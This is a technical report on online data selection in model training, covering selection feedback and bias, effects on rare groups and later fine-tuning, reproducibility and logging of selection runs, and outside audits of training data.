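The program can keep skipping a group of examples if leaving the group out does not raise its score. This happens under reducible loss when the reference model does badly on the group. The learner's loss stays high because it never trains on those examples, but the score subtracts an equally high reference loss. The group can then move up the ranking only when the scores of other groups fall as the learner improves on them.

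Restarting the reference model from the learner, as BLADE does, can make this worse. If the learner has never learnt a group, the new reference model starts without having learnt it either. Unless the validation data cover the group, the reference model's loss on it stays about as high as the learner's, so the group's scores stay near zero.

Pass-rate selection in reinforcement learning has a similar trap. If the program keeps skipping a problem that the model almost never solves, the model can get better at that problem only by training on related ones.

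### A simulation with three groups

A small simulation shows both kinds of feedback. At each step, the program trains on the one group with the highest score. A clean group starts with a loss of 2.3, about what a learner gets by guessing among ten classes, and the loss falls by 10% whenever the program selects the group. A mislabelled group stays at 2.0 because its labels follow no pattern. High-loss selection gives this sequence:

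| Step | Clean group's loss | Mislabelled group's loss | Group selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 2.00 | Clean |
| 2 | 2.07 | 2.00 | Clean |
| 3 | 1.86 | 2.00 | Mislabelled |
| 4 | 1.86 | 2.00 | Mislabelled |

After two steps, the program switches to selecting the mislabelled group and keeps selecting it, because training on that group doesn't lower its loss. The clean group's loss stays at 1.86, which corresponds to a probability of only 16% for the correct label.

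Now suppose the program uses reducible loss with an accurate reference model, whose loss is 0 on the clean group and 2.0 on the mislabelled one. The mislabelled group's score is always 0. The clean group's score equals its loss, which keeps shrinking but never reaches 0, so the program selects the clean group at every step. After 20 steps, the clean group's loss is 0.28, which corresponds to a 76% probability for the correct label.

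The third group is rare but learnable. It also starts at 2.3 and would also improve by 10% with each update, but the reference model has seen so few examples of it that its loss there is 2.5:

| Step | Clean group's score | Mislabelled group's score | Rare group's score | Group selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 0 | −0.2 | Clean |
| 2 | 2.07 | 0 | −0.2 | Clean |
| 3 | 1.86 | 0 | −0.2 | Clean |
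| 21 | 0.28 | 0 | −0.2 | Clean |

The program never selects the rare group while another score is positive. Using a less accurate reference model doesn't get the rare group selected either. If the reference loss on the clean group is 0.1, the learner's loss on that group falls below it after 30 updates, and the clean group's score turns negative. The program then switches to the mislabelled group, whose score of 0 is higher than the rare group's −0.2. High-loss selection trains on the rare group twice before switching to the mislabelled group.

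With a better reference model, the program would also select the rare group. If the reference loss on that group were 0.5, its score would start at 1.8. The program would first select it at step 4, when the clean group's score has fallen to 1.68, and would then switch back and forth between the two groups.

Real groups are less separate than these. Scores vary within a group, so some rare examples reach the training batch even when their group's average score is low. Training on one group also changes the learner's loss on others. If this makes the learner forget the rare group, the stabilising feedback eventually returns, but only once the loss on that group exceeds 2.5 by more than the best competing score.

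### Where training settles

Ordinary training settles where the average gradient over all the data is zero. With selection, the updates follow the average gradient of the selected examples instead, so training settles where that average is zero. Bonbhel (2026), in *K-ABENA*, writes the relation as follows, in slightly different notation:

$$\bar g_{sel}(\theta) = \bar g_{all}(\theta) + \Delta(\theta)$$

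$\Delta$ is the selection bias, the difference between the two averages. Training with selection can settle only where $\bar g_{all} = -\Delta$. If the bias is not zero at the point where the ordinary average loss is lowest, the next update moves the learner away from that point.

For example, suppose a model has to represent ten numbers, nine 0s and a 10, by a single number $\theta$, with a loss of $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$ on each. The average gradient is $\theta - 1$, so ordinary training settles at the mean, 1. Selection that keeps only the highest-loss example always moves $\theta$ towards the number furthest from it. This is the 10 when $\theta$ is below 5 and a 0 when it is above, so training settles around 5. The selected gradients there alternate between −5 and 5 and average zero, but the average gradient over all ten examples is 4.

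Kawaguchi and Lu (2019), in *Ordered SGD*, worked out which loss high-loss selection minimises. Let $\ell_{(1)} \ge \ell_{(2)} \ge \dots$ be the losses of all $n$ examples in descending order, and $\gamma_j$ the probability that the program both draws the $j$-th example as a candidate and keeps it. If it keeps $b$ examples per step, selection minimises

$$L_b(\theta) = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\gamma_j\,\ell_{(j)}(\theta)$$

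The gradient computed on the selected examples is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of this loss. Selection therefore changes the training objective systematically, giving more weight to examples near the top of the ranking.

The weights fall steeply as a candidate's rank drops. When the program keeps 32 of 320 candidates from a large dataset, the formula for the weights implies that it almost always keeps a candidate from the top 5% of the whole dataset. It keeps a candidate at the 10% mark about half of the time, and one at the 15% mark less than 1% of the time. A group whose scores are only slightly too low can therefore lose nearly all of its training.

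The argument also applies to RHO-LOSS with a fixed reference model. Each reference loss is a constant, so subtracting it changes the ranking of examples but not their gradients. The program therefore minimises the same kind of objective, using reducible losses instead of losses. In the example with ten numbers, a perfect reference model, which predicts 1, removes the harmful bias, and the learner settles at 1 as it does in ordinary training. If the reference model predicts 3 instead, the learner inherits that error and settles at 3. A network with millions of parameters has more freedom than this one-number model and can do better than its reference model on many examples.

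The argument also does not apply when a network is large enough to fit every example perfectly and reaches a point where every gradient is zero, because it then makes no difference which examples the program selects. Bonbhel adds that the bias can disappear if the program relaxes its selection over time, as prioritised replay does when it phases in the full correction. Many large runs stop long before they converge, and for those the argument describes the direction in which selection pulls the learner, not its final state.

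### When selection bias improves the model

Mindermann and colleagues argue that selection bias can improve test performance. To support this, they cite Kawaguchi and Lu, whose method consistently had lower test error than ordinary training, and *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* by Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021).

In active learning, a program chooses which examples people should label. Farquhar and colleagues derived weights that remove the resulting bias, which lets them compare training with and without it. If $M$ of $N$ examples receive labels, and the program chose the $m$-th of these with probability $q_m$, the weight is

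$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

If the program chooses uniformly at random, $q_m = 1/(N-m+1)$ and every weight is 1. Examples that the program was more likely to choose get lower weights. Ordinary importance-sampling weights don't work here because the program can choose each example only once.

The correction helped linear regression, where each example affects the whole fitted line. In neural networks, it was often useless or harmful. A large network trained on little data tends to overfit, and selection bias can reduce this by acting as a regulariser.

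This result shows that selection bias can be useful, but it doesn't show that RHO-LOSS's bias is useful. The experiments used large networks and relatively little data, whereas a run on web data may never repeat an example and has much less opportunity to overfit. The argument also concerns average performance, which can improve while performance on a small group gets worse.

### Which groups selection favours

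Mindermann and colleagues left open how selection affects accuracy on minority groups. In the simulation, what happens to the rare group depends on how well the reference model performs on it, so the effect is likely to differ between reference models.

High-loss selection can favour small groups. In one of Kawaguchi and Lu's examples, a classifier has to separate points on rings, with 40 points on two inner rings and 960 on two outer ones. Ordinary training largely ignored the inner rings, while high-loss selection captured them better and classified more points correctly. Kawaguchi and Lu note that small clusters help in this way only if they are not outliers or noise.

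But selecting a rare group doesn't guarantee that the learner learns it. Bonbhel tested this on artificial data that imitate card fraud, with 34 frauds among 20,000 payments. One method dropped only the 28% of examples with the lowest loss. Another kept the 60% with the highest loss and a random 30% of the rest, and gave the sampled examples larger weights to make up for those it had dropped. The table shows the AUC, the probability that the model gives a random fraud a higher score than a random legitimate payment. It also shows accuracy on a medical dataset without such an imbalance:

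| Method | AUC on fraud | Accuracy on medical data |
|---|---|---|
| Training on all examples | 0.9998 | 97.2% |
| High-loss selection | 0.45 | 97.5% |
| Selection with corrected weights | 0.9991 | 97.2% |

High-loss selection did no better than guessing on the fraud data, even though it probably kept nearly every fraud. It dropped the payments that looked least like fraud, so the remaining legitimate payments looked more like fraud on average, and there were far too few real frauds to outweigh this shift. Two related selection methods also failed, and choosing examples separately within each class did not help. All of these methods worked when 5% of the payments were frauds.

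In this test, the correction cut the selection bias by a factor of 38 but made the gradient about ten times more variable. With AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, the corrected method reached an AUC of only 0.81. Most selection runs use optimisers of the Adam family, so the correction may not transfer to them. All of these experiments used small models, and each fraud result comes from only five runs, so they are more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for predicting what would happen in a large run.

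### Effects on later training

Developers often fine-tune a language model several times, for instance on general instructions and then on maths and code. The data selected at one stage determine the parameters the next stage starts from. In *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026) ask whether a selection method that does well at the current stage can make later stages harder.

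Their theoretical argument uses the next task's gradient. If a step uses the selected examples' average gradient $\bar g_S$, the loss on the next task changes by approximately

$$-\eta\,\bar g_S\cdot\nabla L_{next}(\theta)$$

Suppose the current task's gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the next task's is $(0, 1)$. Selections with average gradients of $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1, -0.5)$ help the current task equally, so a score based on that task would be the same for both. However, the first selection also helps the next task, while the second harms it.

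Yang and colleagues compared seven selection methods on a sequence of five stages: general instructions, maths, code, reasoning and safety. They describe the learner as an open model with about 8 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of additional parameters. Each method selected 25% of the data. The table shows averages over three runs:

| Selection method | Current stage | Early learning on next stage | Forgetting | Shifted tests | Update concentration |
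|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 0.61 | 4.8 | 54.0 | 0.31 |
| High loss | 61.9 | 0.54 | 8.6 | 48.1 | 0.58 |
| Large gradients | 62.4 | 0.52 | 9.4 | 46.5 | 0.63 |
| Diversity | 59.5 | 0.63 | 4.3 | 55.7 | 0.27 |
| Quality | 61.1 | 0.57 | 7.5 | 50.2 | 0.49 |
| Utility and diversity | 62.0 | 0.62 | 5.5 | 55.0 | 0.39 |
| LHAS | 61.4 | 0.67 | 3.9 | 58.2 | 0.25 |

Forgetting is how far scores on previous stages fall, on average, from their earlier best. The shifted tests use data unlike the training data. Update concentration is the share of variation in the selected gradients that lies along a single direction. Selecting by large gradients gave the best result at the current stage but did worst on every later measure. It needed about 1.35 times as many selected tokens as LHAS to reach the same early score on the next task.

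LHAS, the paper's own method, adds three terms to the utility-and-diversity score: a reward for covering neglected skills, a reward for helping on a small sample that stands in for future tasks, and a penalty for repeating similar choices. The sample gives LHAS information about later stages that the other methods lack, which may explain part of its lead.

The harm also depended on task order, and was greatest when the next stage had little in common with the current one, such as maths followed by code. When neighbouring stages shared many skills, selecting by loss or gradient could help the next stage. Keeping 50% of the data improved every method's combined long-term score, but selecting by high loss (0.56) or large gradients (0.55) still scored lower than random selection (0.63).

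These numbers need independent confirmation. The paper does not name the model, lists some datasets as alternatives and refers to an "intended implementation". It also defines a "myopia gap" as the difference between a method's short-term and long-term rank, but the gap it reports doesn't fit its own results. Selecting by large gradients falls from first to last of the seven methods on the combined score, which should give the maximum gap of 1, but the paper reports 0.47. The paper did not test reducible loss, so whether RHO-LOSS slows later learning remains unknown.

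### The effect of a single update

Feedback also makes it harder to measure how much one batch contributed to the final model. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two methods, both of which reduce or remove the effect of one update. Replay then trains the altered learner on the same later data, while an intervention lets the altered learner influence its later data. For online selection, an intervention means recomputing the selection of later batches with the altered model.

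In the high-loss simulation with two groups, the original run trains on the clean group at steps 1 and 2 and on the mislabelled group at steps 3 and 4. Suppose the update at step 1 has no effect:

| Procedure | Groups used at steps 2, 3 and 4 | Final loss on the clean group |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | Clean, mislabelled, mislabelled | 1.86 |
| Replay without the first update | Clean, mislabelled, mislabelled | 2.07 |
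| Recomputation without the first update | Clean, clean, mislabelled | 1.86 |

The first update lowered the final loss by 0.21 when measured by replay, but made no difference when measured by recomputation. In the recomputed run, the program selected the clean group one more time, which made up for the missing update. Stabilising feedback can hide the effect of a missing update in this way, and self-reinforcing feedback can enlarge it.

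Rege proves that the effect of an intervention equals the average replay effect plus a correction for the change in later data, and gives a case in which the replay and intervention effects have opposite signs. He also proves that even replaying every possible sequence of later data generally isn't enough to determine the full effect. His framework covers agents that gather data from an environment they don't fully know. In online selection from a fixed dataset, the developer has both the selection rule and the candidates, so they can measure the effect by recomputing the selections and repeating the rest of the run.

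### Diagnostics for a running system

The selection rate of each group is the most direct check on whether the feedback is working as intended. It is the group's share of the training batches divided by its share of the candidate batches. Uniform sampling would give a rate of 1. If a language makes up 5% of the candidates and 1% of the selected texts, its rate is 0.2. Groups can be classes, sources or languages, or clusters of similar examples if no labels exist.

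A low rate is not a problem in itself, because a program should skip what the learner already knows. The two losses help to explain it:

| Learner's loss on the group | Reference model's loss | Likely reason for a low selection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The learner has already learnt the group |
| High | Low | Other groups score even higher for now |
| High | High | The labels are wrong, or the reference model has not learnt the group |
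| Low | High | The learner has overtaken the reference model |

When both losses are high, a developer can tell noise from a neglected group only by looking at some of the examples. The developer should also test accuracy on each group, because the fraud experiment shows that a normal selection rate isn't enough.

The distribution of scores over time shows whether the loop is settling. In a healthy run, the highest scores fall as the learner improves, and the scores of the groups that the program trains on move closer together. A cluster of low scores that never moves suggests a group like the rare one in the simulation. Plotting the lowest score that still gets into the training batch shows how far each group is from being selected.

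The share of examples never selected shows lasting exclusion only when compared with the share expected under random selection. At a filtering ratio of 0.9, random selection would leave $0.9^E$ of the dataset unused after $E$ epochs, which is 35% after 10 epochs and 0.5% after 50. If 30% is still unused after 50 epochs, the selection rule is consistently rejecting those examples. In a run of less than one epoch, at least 90% of the dataset remains unused under any selection rule, so the selection rate for each group of examples is more informative.

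A second run with a different random initialisation shows how much selection depends on the learner. Both runs should receive the same candidate batches in the same order. At a filtering ratio of 0.9, two unrelated selections would share about 10% of their examples. A much larger overlap means the data and the reference model largely determine the choices, and both runs probably neglect the same groups. A small overlap means the choices depend heavily on the learner's state. Tiny numerical differences can make even runs with identical settings diverge, so it is useful to compare against a repeat with the same initialisation.

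Finally, a uniformly sampled control stream provides data that the selection rule has not influenced. If the program draws the candidate batch uniformly, that batch can serve as the control stream for measurement, because scoring already computes the learner's loss on every candidate. The loss on the training batch cannot replace this measurement. Farquhar and colleagues show that if a program never selects some examples, even a correctly weighted estimate leaves out their share of the average loss. If 5% of the data have a loss of 3 and are never selected, the estimate is 0.15 too low.

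Comparing gradients on the control stream with gradients on the selected examples also measures the selection bias $\Delta$. In Bonbhel's fraud experiment, the bias was eventually about 200 times as large as the average gradient over all the data, so selection almost entirely determined the direction of training.

The program can also train on the control stream, which gives every example some chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking an example at random with a small probability $\epsilon$ and following the selection rule otherwise. Suppose the program in the three-group simulation trains on the control stream every tenth step, rotating through the groups. The rare group then gets ten updates in 300 steps, and its loss falls from 2.3 to 0.8. This lowers its score from −0.2 to −1.7, so the selection rule is even less likely to choose it, and the control stream remains its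 only source of training.

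## Recording and reproducing a run

Because the learner's parameters help determine every batch, "reproducing" a run with online selection can mean three different things:

| Goal | Procedure | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Train again on the logged batches | These batches produce this model |
| Recomputation | Train again and choose every batch again | The selection rule also chose these batches |
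| Statistical match | Train afresh with new seeds | The method usually gives similar results |

### What each kind of match proves

In replay, the program reads each training batch from the selection log and applies only the update equation. It needs no reference model and does no scoring, so it takes less compute than the original run. For JEST at a filtering ratio of 0.8 with stored reference embeddings, replay takes 3 units of compute per selected example instead of 7. If the replayed model matches the original, the logged data are enough to produce the model, but the match doesn't show why those examples were in the batches. If a bug had paired the stored reference losses with the wrong examples, the replayed model would still match.

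Recomputing a run uses both the selection equation and the update equation. If the batches and final parameters match those of the original run, the selection rule explains every choice. This tests the code that ran, which may differ from the published description. For example, a JEST run recomputed without the pseudocode's factor of 100 would not match the original.

With a fresh run, the developer compares final accuracy and each group's selection rate with the original run's, rather than trying to match individual batches. If the original run reached 72.0% and five fresh runs reach between 71.6% and 72.3%, the results support the claim about the method. The comparison can't show which data produced the original model, since many different sequences of batches could lead to 72%.

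### Rounding errors at the cutoff

Recomputing a value can give a different result because computers round after almost every calculation, so the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding 1 to this number twice therefore leaves it unchanged, but adding 1 + 1 first gives 16,777,218.

A GPU splits long sums across thousands of threads, and different GPU models split them differently. The number of machines also affects the result, because it changes the order in which the program adds up their gradients. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes of differences between runs. Some processors round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same seed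 also gives different random numbers on different platforms.

In a shuffled run, these errors change the parameters slightly but don't change which examples are in the next batch, because the seed fixes the data order regardless of the parameters. Donaghy and colleagues made their data order depend only on the seed and the list of dataset files, so it stays the same when the number of machines changes.

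In online selection, a cutoff can turn a tiny difference in scores into a different batch. Suppose two candidates for the last place in the batch have scores of 0.5001 and 0.4999. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format widely used in training, the closest values to 0.5 are about 0.498 and 0.504. Both scores round to 0.5, so which one is selected depends on how the sorting routine breaks ties.

Storing the scores in 32 bits helps only if the losses used to compute them are accurate enough. Reducible loss is especially sensitive to errors in those losses because it is often a small difference between two larger numbers. Between 2 and 4, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.016 apart, so the difference between two rounded losses in that range is always a multiple of that spacing. A fixed tie-breaking rule, such as preferring the example that comes first in the dataset, makes the choice repeatable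 when scores are equal, but it doesn't help when an error ranks the wrong candidate higher.

A rough calculation shows how much precision matters. Suppose RHO-LOSS keeps 32 of 320 candidates and their scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest-scoring candidate it keeps is then ahead of the highest-scoring one it rejects by about 0.018 on average. An error of 0.000001 in the difference between their scores would reverse their order about once in 36,000 steps. An error of 0.004, which is plausible with bfloat16, would do so about once in nine steps. Each reversal replaces one of the 32 examples in the batch, which usually changes the update far more than the rounding error alone would have, and this changes all later scores.

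### Errors in JEST's random draws

JEST draws its candidates at random, but repeating the random numbers does not guarantee the same examples. Because the program multiplies the scores by 100, an error of 0.001 changes a candidate's odds by a factor of

$$e^{100\times 0.001} = e^{0.1} \approx 1.105$$

or about 10%. Without the factor of 100, the change would be 0.1%. Rounding to bfloat16 can cause an error of this size by itself when a score lies between 0.25 and 0.5.

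Suppose two candidates have equal scores, and the program takes the first if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.5. An error of 0.001 in favour of the first candidate raises this threshold to 0.525. A random number of 0.51 then selects the second candidate in the run without the error and the first in the run with it. If one pair differs in the first of JEST's 16 chunks, it also affects the probabilities in the other 15.

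The method of drawing candidates affects how far an error spreads. One common method divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals sized by the candidates' probabilities and picks the candidate whose interval contains the random number. An error in one probability then shifts the boundaries of many other intervals. A more robust method adds a separate random number from a Gumbel distribution to each candidate's multiplied score and keeps the candidates with the highest totals. This gives the same selection probabilities as drawing candidates one after another without replacement, but small errors can change the result only near the cutoff. The random numbers can come from a counter-based generator, like the one Donaghy and colleagues use, which calculates each number directly from the seed and a position, so the numbers don't depend on how the machines divide the work.

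### How far repeated runs drift apart

Small changes early in training can have large effects even without data selection. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) compared two runs with the same seed after multiplying a single weight in one of them by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of their predictions, compared with 5.19% for networks trained with different seeds.

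Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested when this sensitivity ends. At different points in training a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, they made a slightly altered copy and then trained both networks on identical batches. They measured the loss barrier, the largest rise in loss on a straight line between the two final sets of parameters. A high barrier means the networks have reached different solutions. Altering one weight at the start was enough to produce a high barrier, but the same changes had much less effect from 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only changes of about 10% of the weights' initial scale still produced a barrier.

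Unlike in a simple chaotic system, the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also found an early phase in which a change of size $10^{-7}$ could produce a substantial barrier, followed by a much more stable phase.

Stability also depends on the initial weights and the training settings. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, although longer pretraining made some language models less stable during fine-tuning. A longer learning-rate warm-up and larger batches improved stability, while the Adam optimiser reduced it.

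In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on one type matched exactly, but runs on different types ended with different weights. Even with the same seed and deterministic settings, PyTorch's random number function gave inconsistent results for long inputs, so they had to write their own version of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

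None of these experiments used online selection, so we can only infer its effect on divergence. It probably makes runs diverge more. Srivastava and colleagues found that changing the data order separated models more than changing the GPU type did, and a selection cutoff can turn a hardware difference into a difference in which examples are used for training. The cutoff can still do this late in training, when a run on shuffled data has become resistant to small errors. But stabilising feedback may lead two runs to train on similar groups of examples even when they choose different individual ones. The runs could then reach similar accuracy with little overlap in their batches.

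### Deterministic training and its cost

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish deterministic programs, which give the same result every time on the same machine and software, from bitwise reproducible ones, which give the same result down to the last bit on different hardware. The deterministic mode in common machine-learning software provides only determinism.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) made results reproducible by fixing the order of additions. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum. The paper's library, RepOps, calculates these sums in parallel but adds the terms within each one in a fixed order. With RepOps, training a one-billion-parameter Llama model took 67% longer than with ordinary PyTorch on an A100 GPU and 374% longer on an older T4. This version of RepOps worked only with 32-bit numbers on a single GPU.

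Srivastava and colleagues allowed the original and repeated runs to use different GPUs and corrected for the resulting numerical differences. They calculated in 64 bits and rounded to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most of these differences because they first appear in the last digits. Occasionally, two GPUs' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so one rounds up and the other rounds down. The original run therefore logs its rounding direction for results near a boundary, and the repeated run copies it. This gave identical weights for all pairs of the three GPU types they tested, both when training an image classifier and when fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model.

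A selection log is similar to a rounding log. It records which side of the cutoff each candidate fell on, so that a repeated run can make the same selections even if its scores are not exactly the same. The rounding log is much larger, at 18 to 20 MB per step for GPT-2, although the repeated run needed only about 20 corrections per step. Srivastava and colleagues report that their method made the original run take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long.

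Donaghy and colleagues extended RepOps to a full pretraining run of a 1.6-billion-parameter language model on 48 GPUs. They also fixed the order in which the machines combine their gradients, so that anyone can repeat a training step on a single device and compare the result bit for bit. On all 48 GPUs, ordinary PyTorch was 5.2 times as fast as this setup. The released run also hashed the model's state at every step, producing a short fingerprint that changes if any part of that state changes. Ordinary PyTorch was 6.7 times as fast as the setup with hashing.

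These figures understate the slowdown from reproducibility alone, because the reproducible run used 8-bit arithmetic and PyTorch used 16-bit. With 16-bit arithmetic in both, PyTorch was 8.8 times as fast. *Verde* reports a much lower overhead of 67%, probably because it compared both versions in 32-bit arithmetic, which is slower than what PyTorch normally uses for large runs.

In principle, this kind of arithmetic would let an online selection run be recomputed exactly, since scoring, subtracting and sorting are ordinary operations too. None of the three papers tested this. The training updates would have to be reproducible as well as the scoring, because otherwise the parameters would differ after the first update. A fivefold slowdown would also more than cancel JEST's estimated saving of about two to three times over SigLIP's uniform sampling, unless the uniform run had to be reproducible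 as well.

Replay is easier than recomputation because the log removes the sensitivity to the cutoff. Without reproducible arithmetic, the replayed parameters still drift on different hardware, but only as they would in a shuffled run. Restarting from a stored checkpoint every few hundred steps keeps the drift from building up. In *REPLAYAUDIT*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit-exactly on language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They supplied the original batches, so the result supports replay but not recomputation.

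### What to record

Saving only the model's parameters is not enough for any exact repetition. Xia and colleagues also saved the optimiser's running averages, the learning-rate schedule, the step counters, the random state and the position in the dataset. A run with online selection needs further records:

| Record | Needed for replay | Needed for recomputation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and full optimiser state | Yes | Yes | The optimiser's state affects each update and, in some methods, the scores |
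| Random state | Yes | Yes | It controls dropout, image cropping and JEST's draws |
| Candidate order | Yes | Yes | The log identifies examples by their position among the candidates |
| Selected examples, in order | Yes | For comparison | They are the training batches |
| Reference model's weights and cached scores | No | Yes | Recalculated scores may differ slightly |
| Numerical precision, software versions and machine layout | For an exact match | For an exact match | They affect rounding |
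| Age of the parameters used for scoring | No | Yes | Older parameters give different scores |

The age of the parameters is easy to overlook. When separate machines score the next batch during training, as Evans and colleagues suggest for JEST, the scores come from parameters that are $a_t$ steps old:

$$\mathcal{T}_t = S(\theta_{t-a_t},\,\mathcal{C}_t)$$

If this delay depends on network traffic, neither a fixed seed nor deterministic arithmetic can reproduce it, so the program has to log $a_t$ at every step. If several scoring machines use different versions of the parameters, the program also has to log which version scored each candidate.

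The order of the selected examples can also matter. In Flexi-JEST's pseudocode, the program trains on every other selected pair at low resolution, so a pair's place in the selected batch determines its resolution. A log with one bit per candidate records which pairs the program selected but not their order. The simplest solution is to sort the selected pairs by their position in the candidate batch before splitting them by resolution.

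Some selection rules have additional state, such as BLADE's restarted reference model or the table of latest losses in Loshchilov and Hutter's method. In reinforcement learning, the log must also contain the answers the model generates, because they are part of the training data.

Reproducing a run requires the original dataset files, because a log of positions is useless without them. Images on the web disappear or change. A hash of each dataset file lets a developer detect these changes, but restoring the data requires a copy.

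Interruptions can also make a log ambiguous. Donaghy and colleagues' run took 29.5 days, including 1.7 days for failures and other engineering problems. After a crash, training resumes from the last checkpoint and repeats some steps, and online selection may choose different batches the second time. The log therefore has to show which attempt led to the final model.

### How much storage the log needs

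For a JEST run on 4 billion examples, the log is small. With 32,768 selected pairs per step, the run has about 122,000 steps. One bit for each of the 163,840 candidates takes 20,480 bytes, so the whole log needs

$$122{,}000 \times 20\text{ KB} \approx 2.5\text{ GB}$$

More detailed logs take more space:

| Contents of the log | Per step | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| One bit per candidate | 20 KB | 2.5 GB |
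| Positions of the selected pairs, in order | 74 KB | 9 GB |
| Each candidate's own score, in 32 bits | 655 KB | 80 GB |
| Full score matrix, in 16 bits | 54 GB | 6.6 million GB |

All but the full matrix are practical. By comparison, a checkpoint of a 1.6-billion-parameter model takes about 19 GB if it stores the parameters and Adam's two running averages in 32 bits.

These figures assume that the program can reconstruct the candidate order from a seed. Otherwise, the log must also include an ID for each of the 20 billion candidates, which adds 80 GB at four bytes per ID. Logs for other methods are also small. A RHO-LOSS log takes 40 bytes per step for 320 candidates, and a log of RHO-1's run on 15 billion tokens takes 1.9 GB at one bit per token.

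### Testing the records early

A developer can test the log by combining replay with recomputation. At each step, the program scores the candidates again and compares the batch it selects with the logged batch. It then trains on the logged batch even if the two differ, so one mismatch does not affect the following steps.

The logged scores help explain mismatches. If a repeated RHO-LOSS step selects 31 of the 32 logged examples and the missing one falls short of the cutoff by 0.0003, rounding is the likely cause. If only 12 examples match, or if the program rejects an example that was far above the cutoff, probably part of the state is missing or the code has changed.

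A test of a few hundred steps before the main run is enough to find most missing records. It should include a restart from a checkpoint and, if possible, a second type of hardware. Records that weren't saved during the run, such as the age of the scoring parameters, usually can't be recovered afterward.

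## Auditing a run from outside

An outside auditor, such as a regulator, customer or copyright holder, has to consider that a developer's records may be false. The auditor may want to know whether the run followed its declared selection rule, or which examples shaped the model. Some of the main methods for checking the rule fix the data order before training, and most methods for tracing the influence of examples assume that removing one example leaves the later data unchanged. With online selection, the order depends on the model, so these methods need changes.

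### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define Proof-of-Training-Data as any procedure that lets a developer convince an auditor which data produced a model. In their version, the developer hands over the dataset, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints. The auditor then has to establish that the checkpoints come from training on the declared data, and that the developer did not construct a different dataset that leads to the same model.

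Retraining a segment between two checkpoints tests for the first kind. Let $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ be the declared parameters at the start and end of the segment, and $\hat W_i$ the auditor's result. The auditor accepts the segment if

$$\frac{\|\hat W_i-W_i\|}{\tfrac12\bigl(\|\hat W_i-W_{i-1}\|+\|W_i-W_{i-1}\|\bigr)}<\epsilon$$

If both runs moved 10 units from the starting point and ended 0.5 units apart, the error is 5%. The tolerance $\epsilon$ allows for differences between machines.

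Retraining takes too much compute to cover every segment, so Choi and colleagues added a test that needs only forward passes. It relies on a network's tendency to overfit temporarily to data it has just seen. They measure this overfitting as the average loss on validation data minus the loss on the example. In their experiments with GPT-2 and the Pythia language models, the difference was highest, on average, at the checkpoint right after the segment that contained the example. Checking 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% of the compute used for training.

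The same effect can reveal skipped data. The auditor measures how much the model's overfitting to each example rose during a segment, and finds the 10th percentile of this increase for the validation texts. Skipped texts would behave like validation texts, so about 10% of them would fall below that value. If only 2% of the declared training texts do, the developer can have skipped at most about 20% of the declared texts.

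This test can't find undeclared data, because the auditor has no copy to test. Retraining can find it, but only in the segments the auditor retrains. Choi and colleagues warn that their method misses small additions, so it can't yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors.

To prevent the second kind of deception, the developer computes the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset. The seed sets the initial parameters and the data order, so changing a single bit of one example changes the entire order. The developer therefore can't adjust the data step by step to steer training towards a chosen model.

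This defence fails under online selection, because no one knows the training batches until the learner has chosen them. Choi and colleagues give this as the reason their protocol does not apply to online or reinforcement learning. They describe a variant for datasets that arrive one after another, with a new seed for each, but each seed still fixes the order within its dataset.

The overfitting test should still work with online selection, since it depends only on which examples the model trained on. Selected examples often start with a higher loss than rejected ones, so the auditor should compare the selected examples with rejected ones that scored just below the cutoff. If both groups show the same rise in overfitting, the selection log is probably false.

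### ZkAudit

An auditor can also check a run without seeing the data or the parameters. A zero-knowledge proof convinces anyone that a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built ZkAudit on such proofs. The developer takes four steps:

1. **Commit.** The developer publishes a hash of every training example, which makes it impossible to change the examples later without detection.
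2. **Order.** A public source of random numbers determines the order of the examples.
3. **Prove.** The developer trains in this order and produces a proof that each update is correct.
4. **Publish.** The developer releases the proofs and a hash of the final parameters.

The auditor can then ask for the result of any function of the data and parameters, with a proof that the result is correct. For example, checking whether any of about 1,000 flower photos resembled a copyright holder's work cost \$108.

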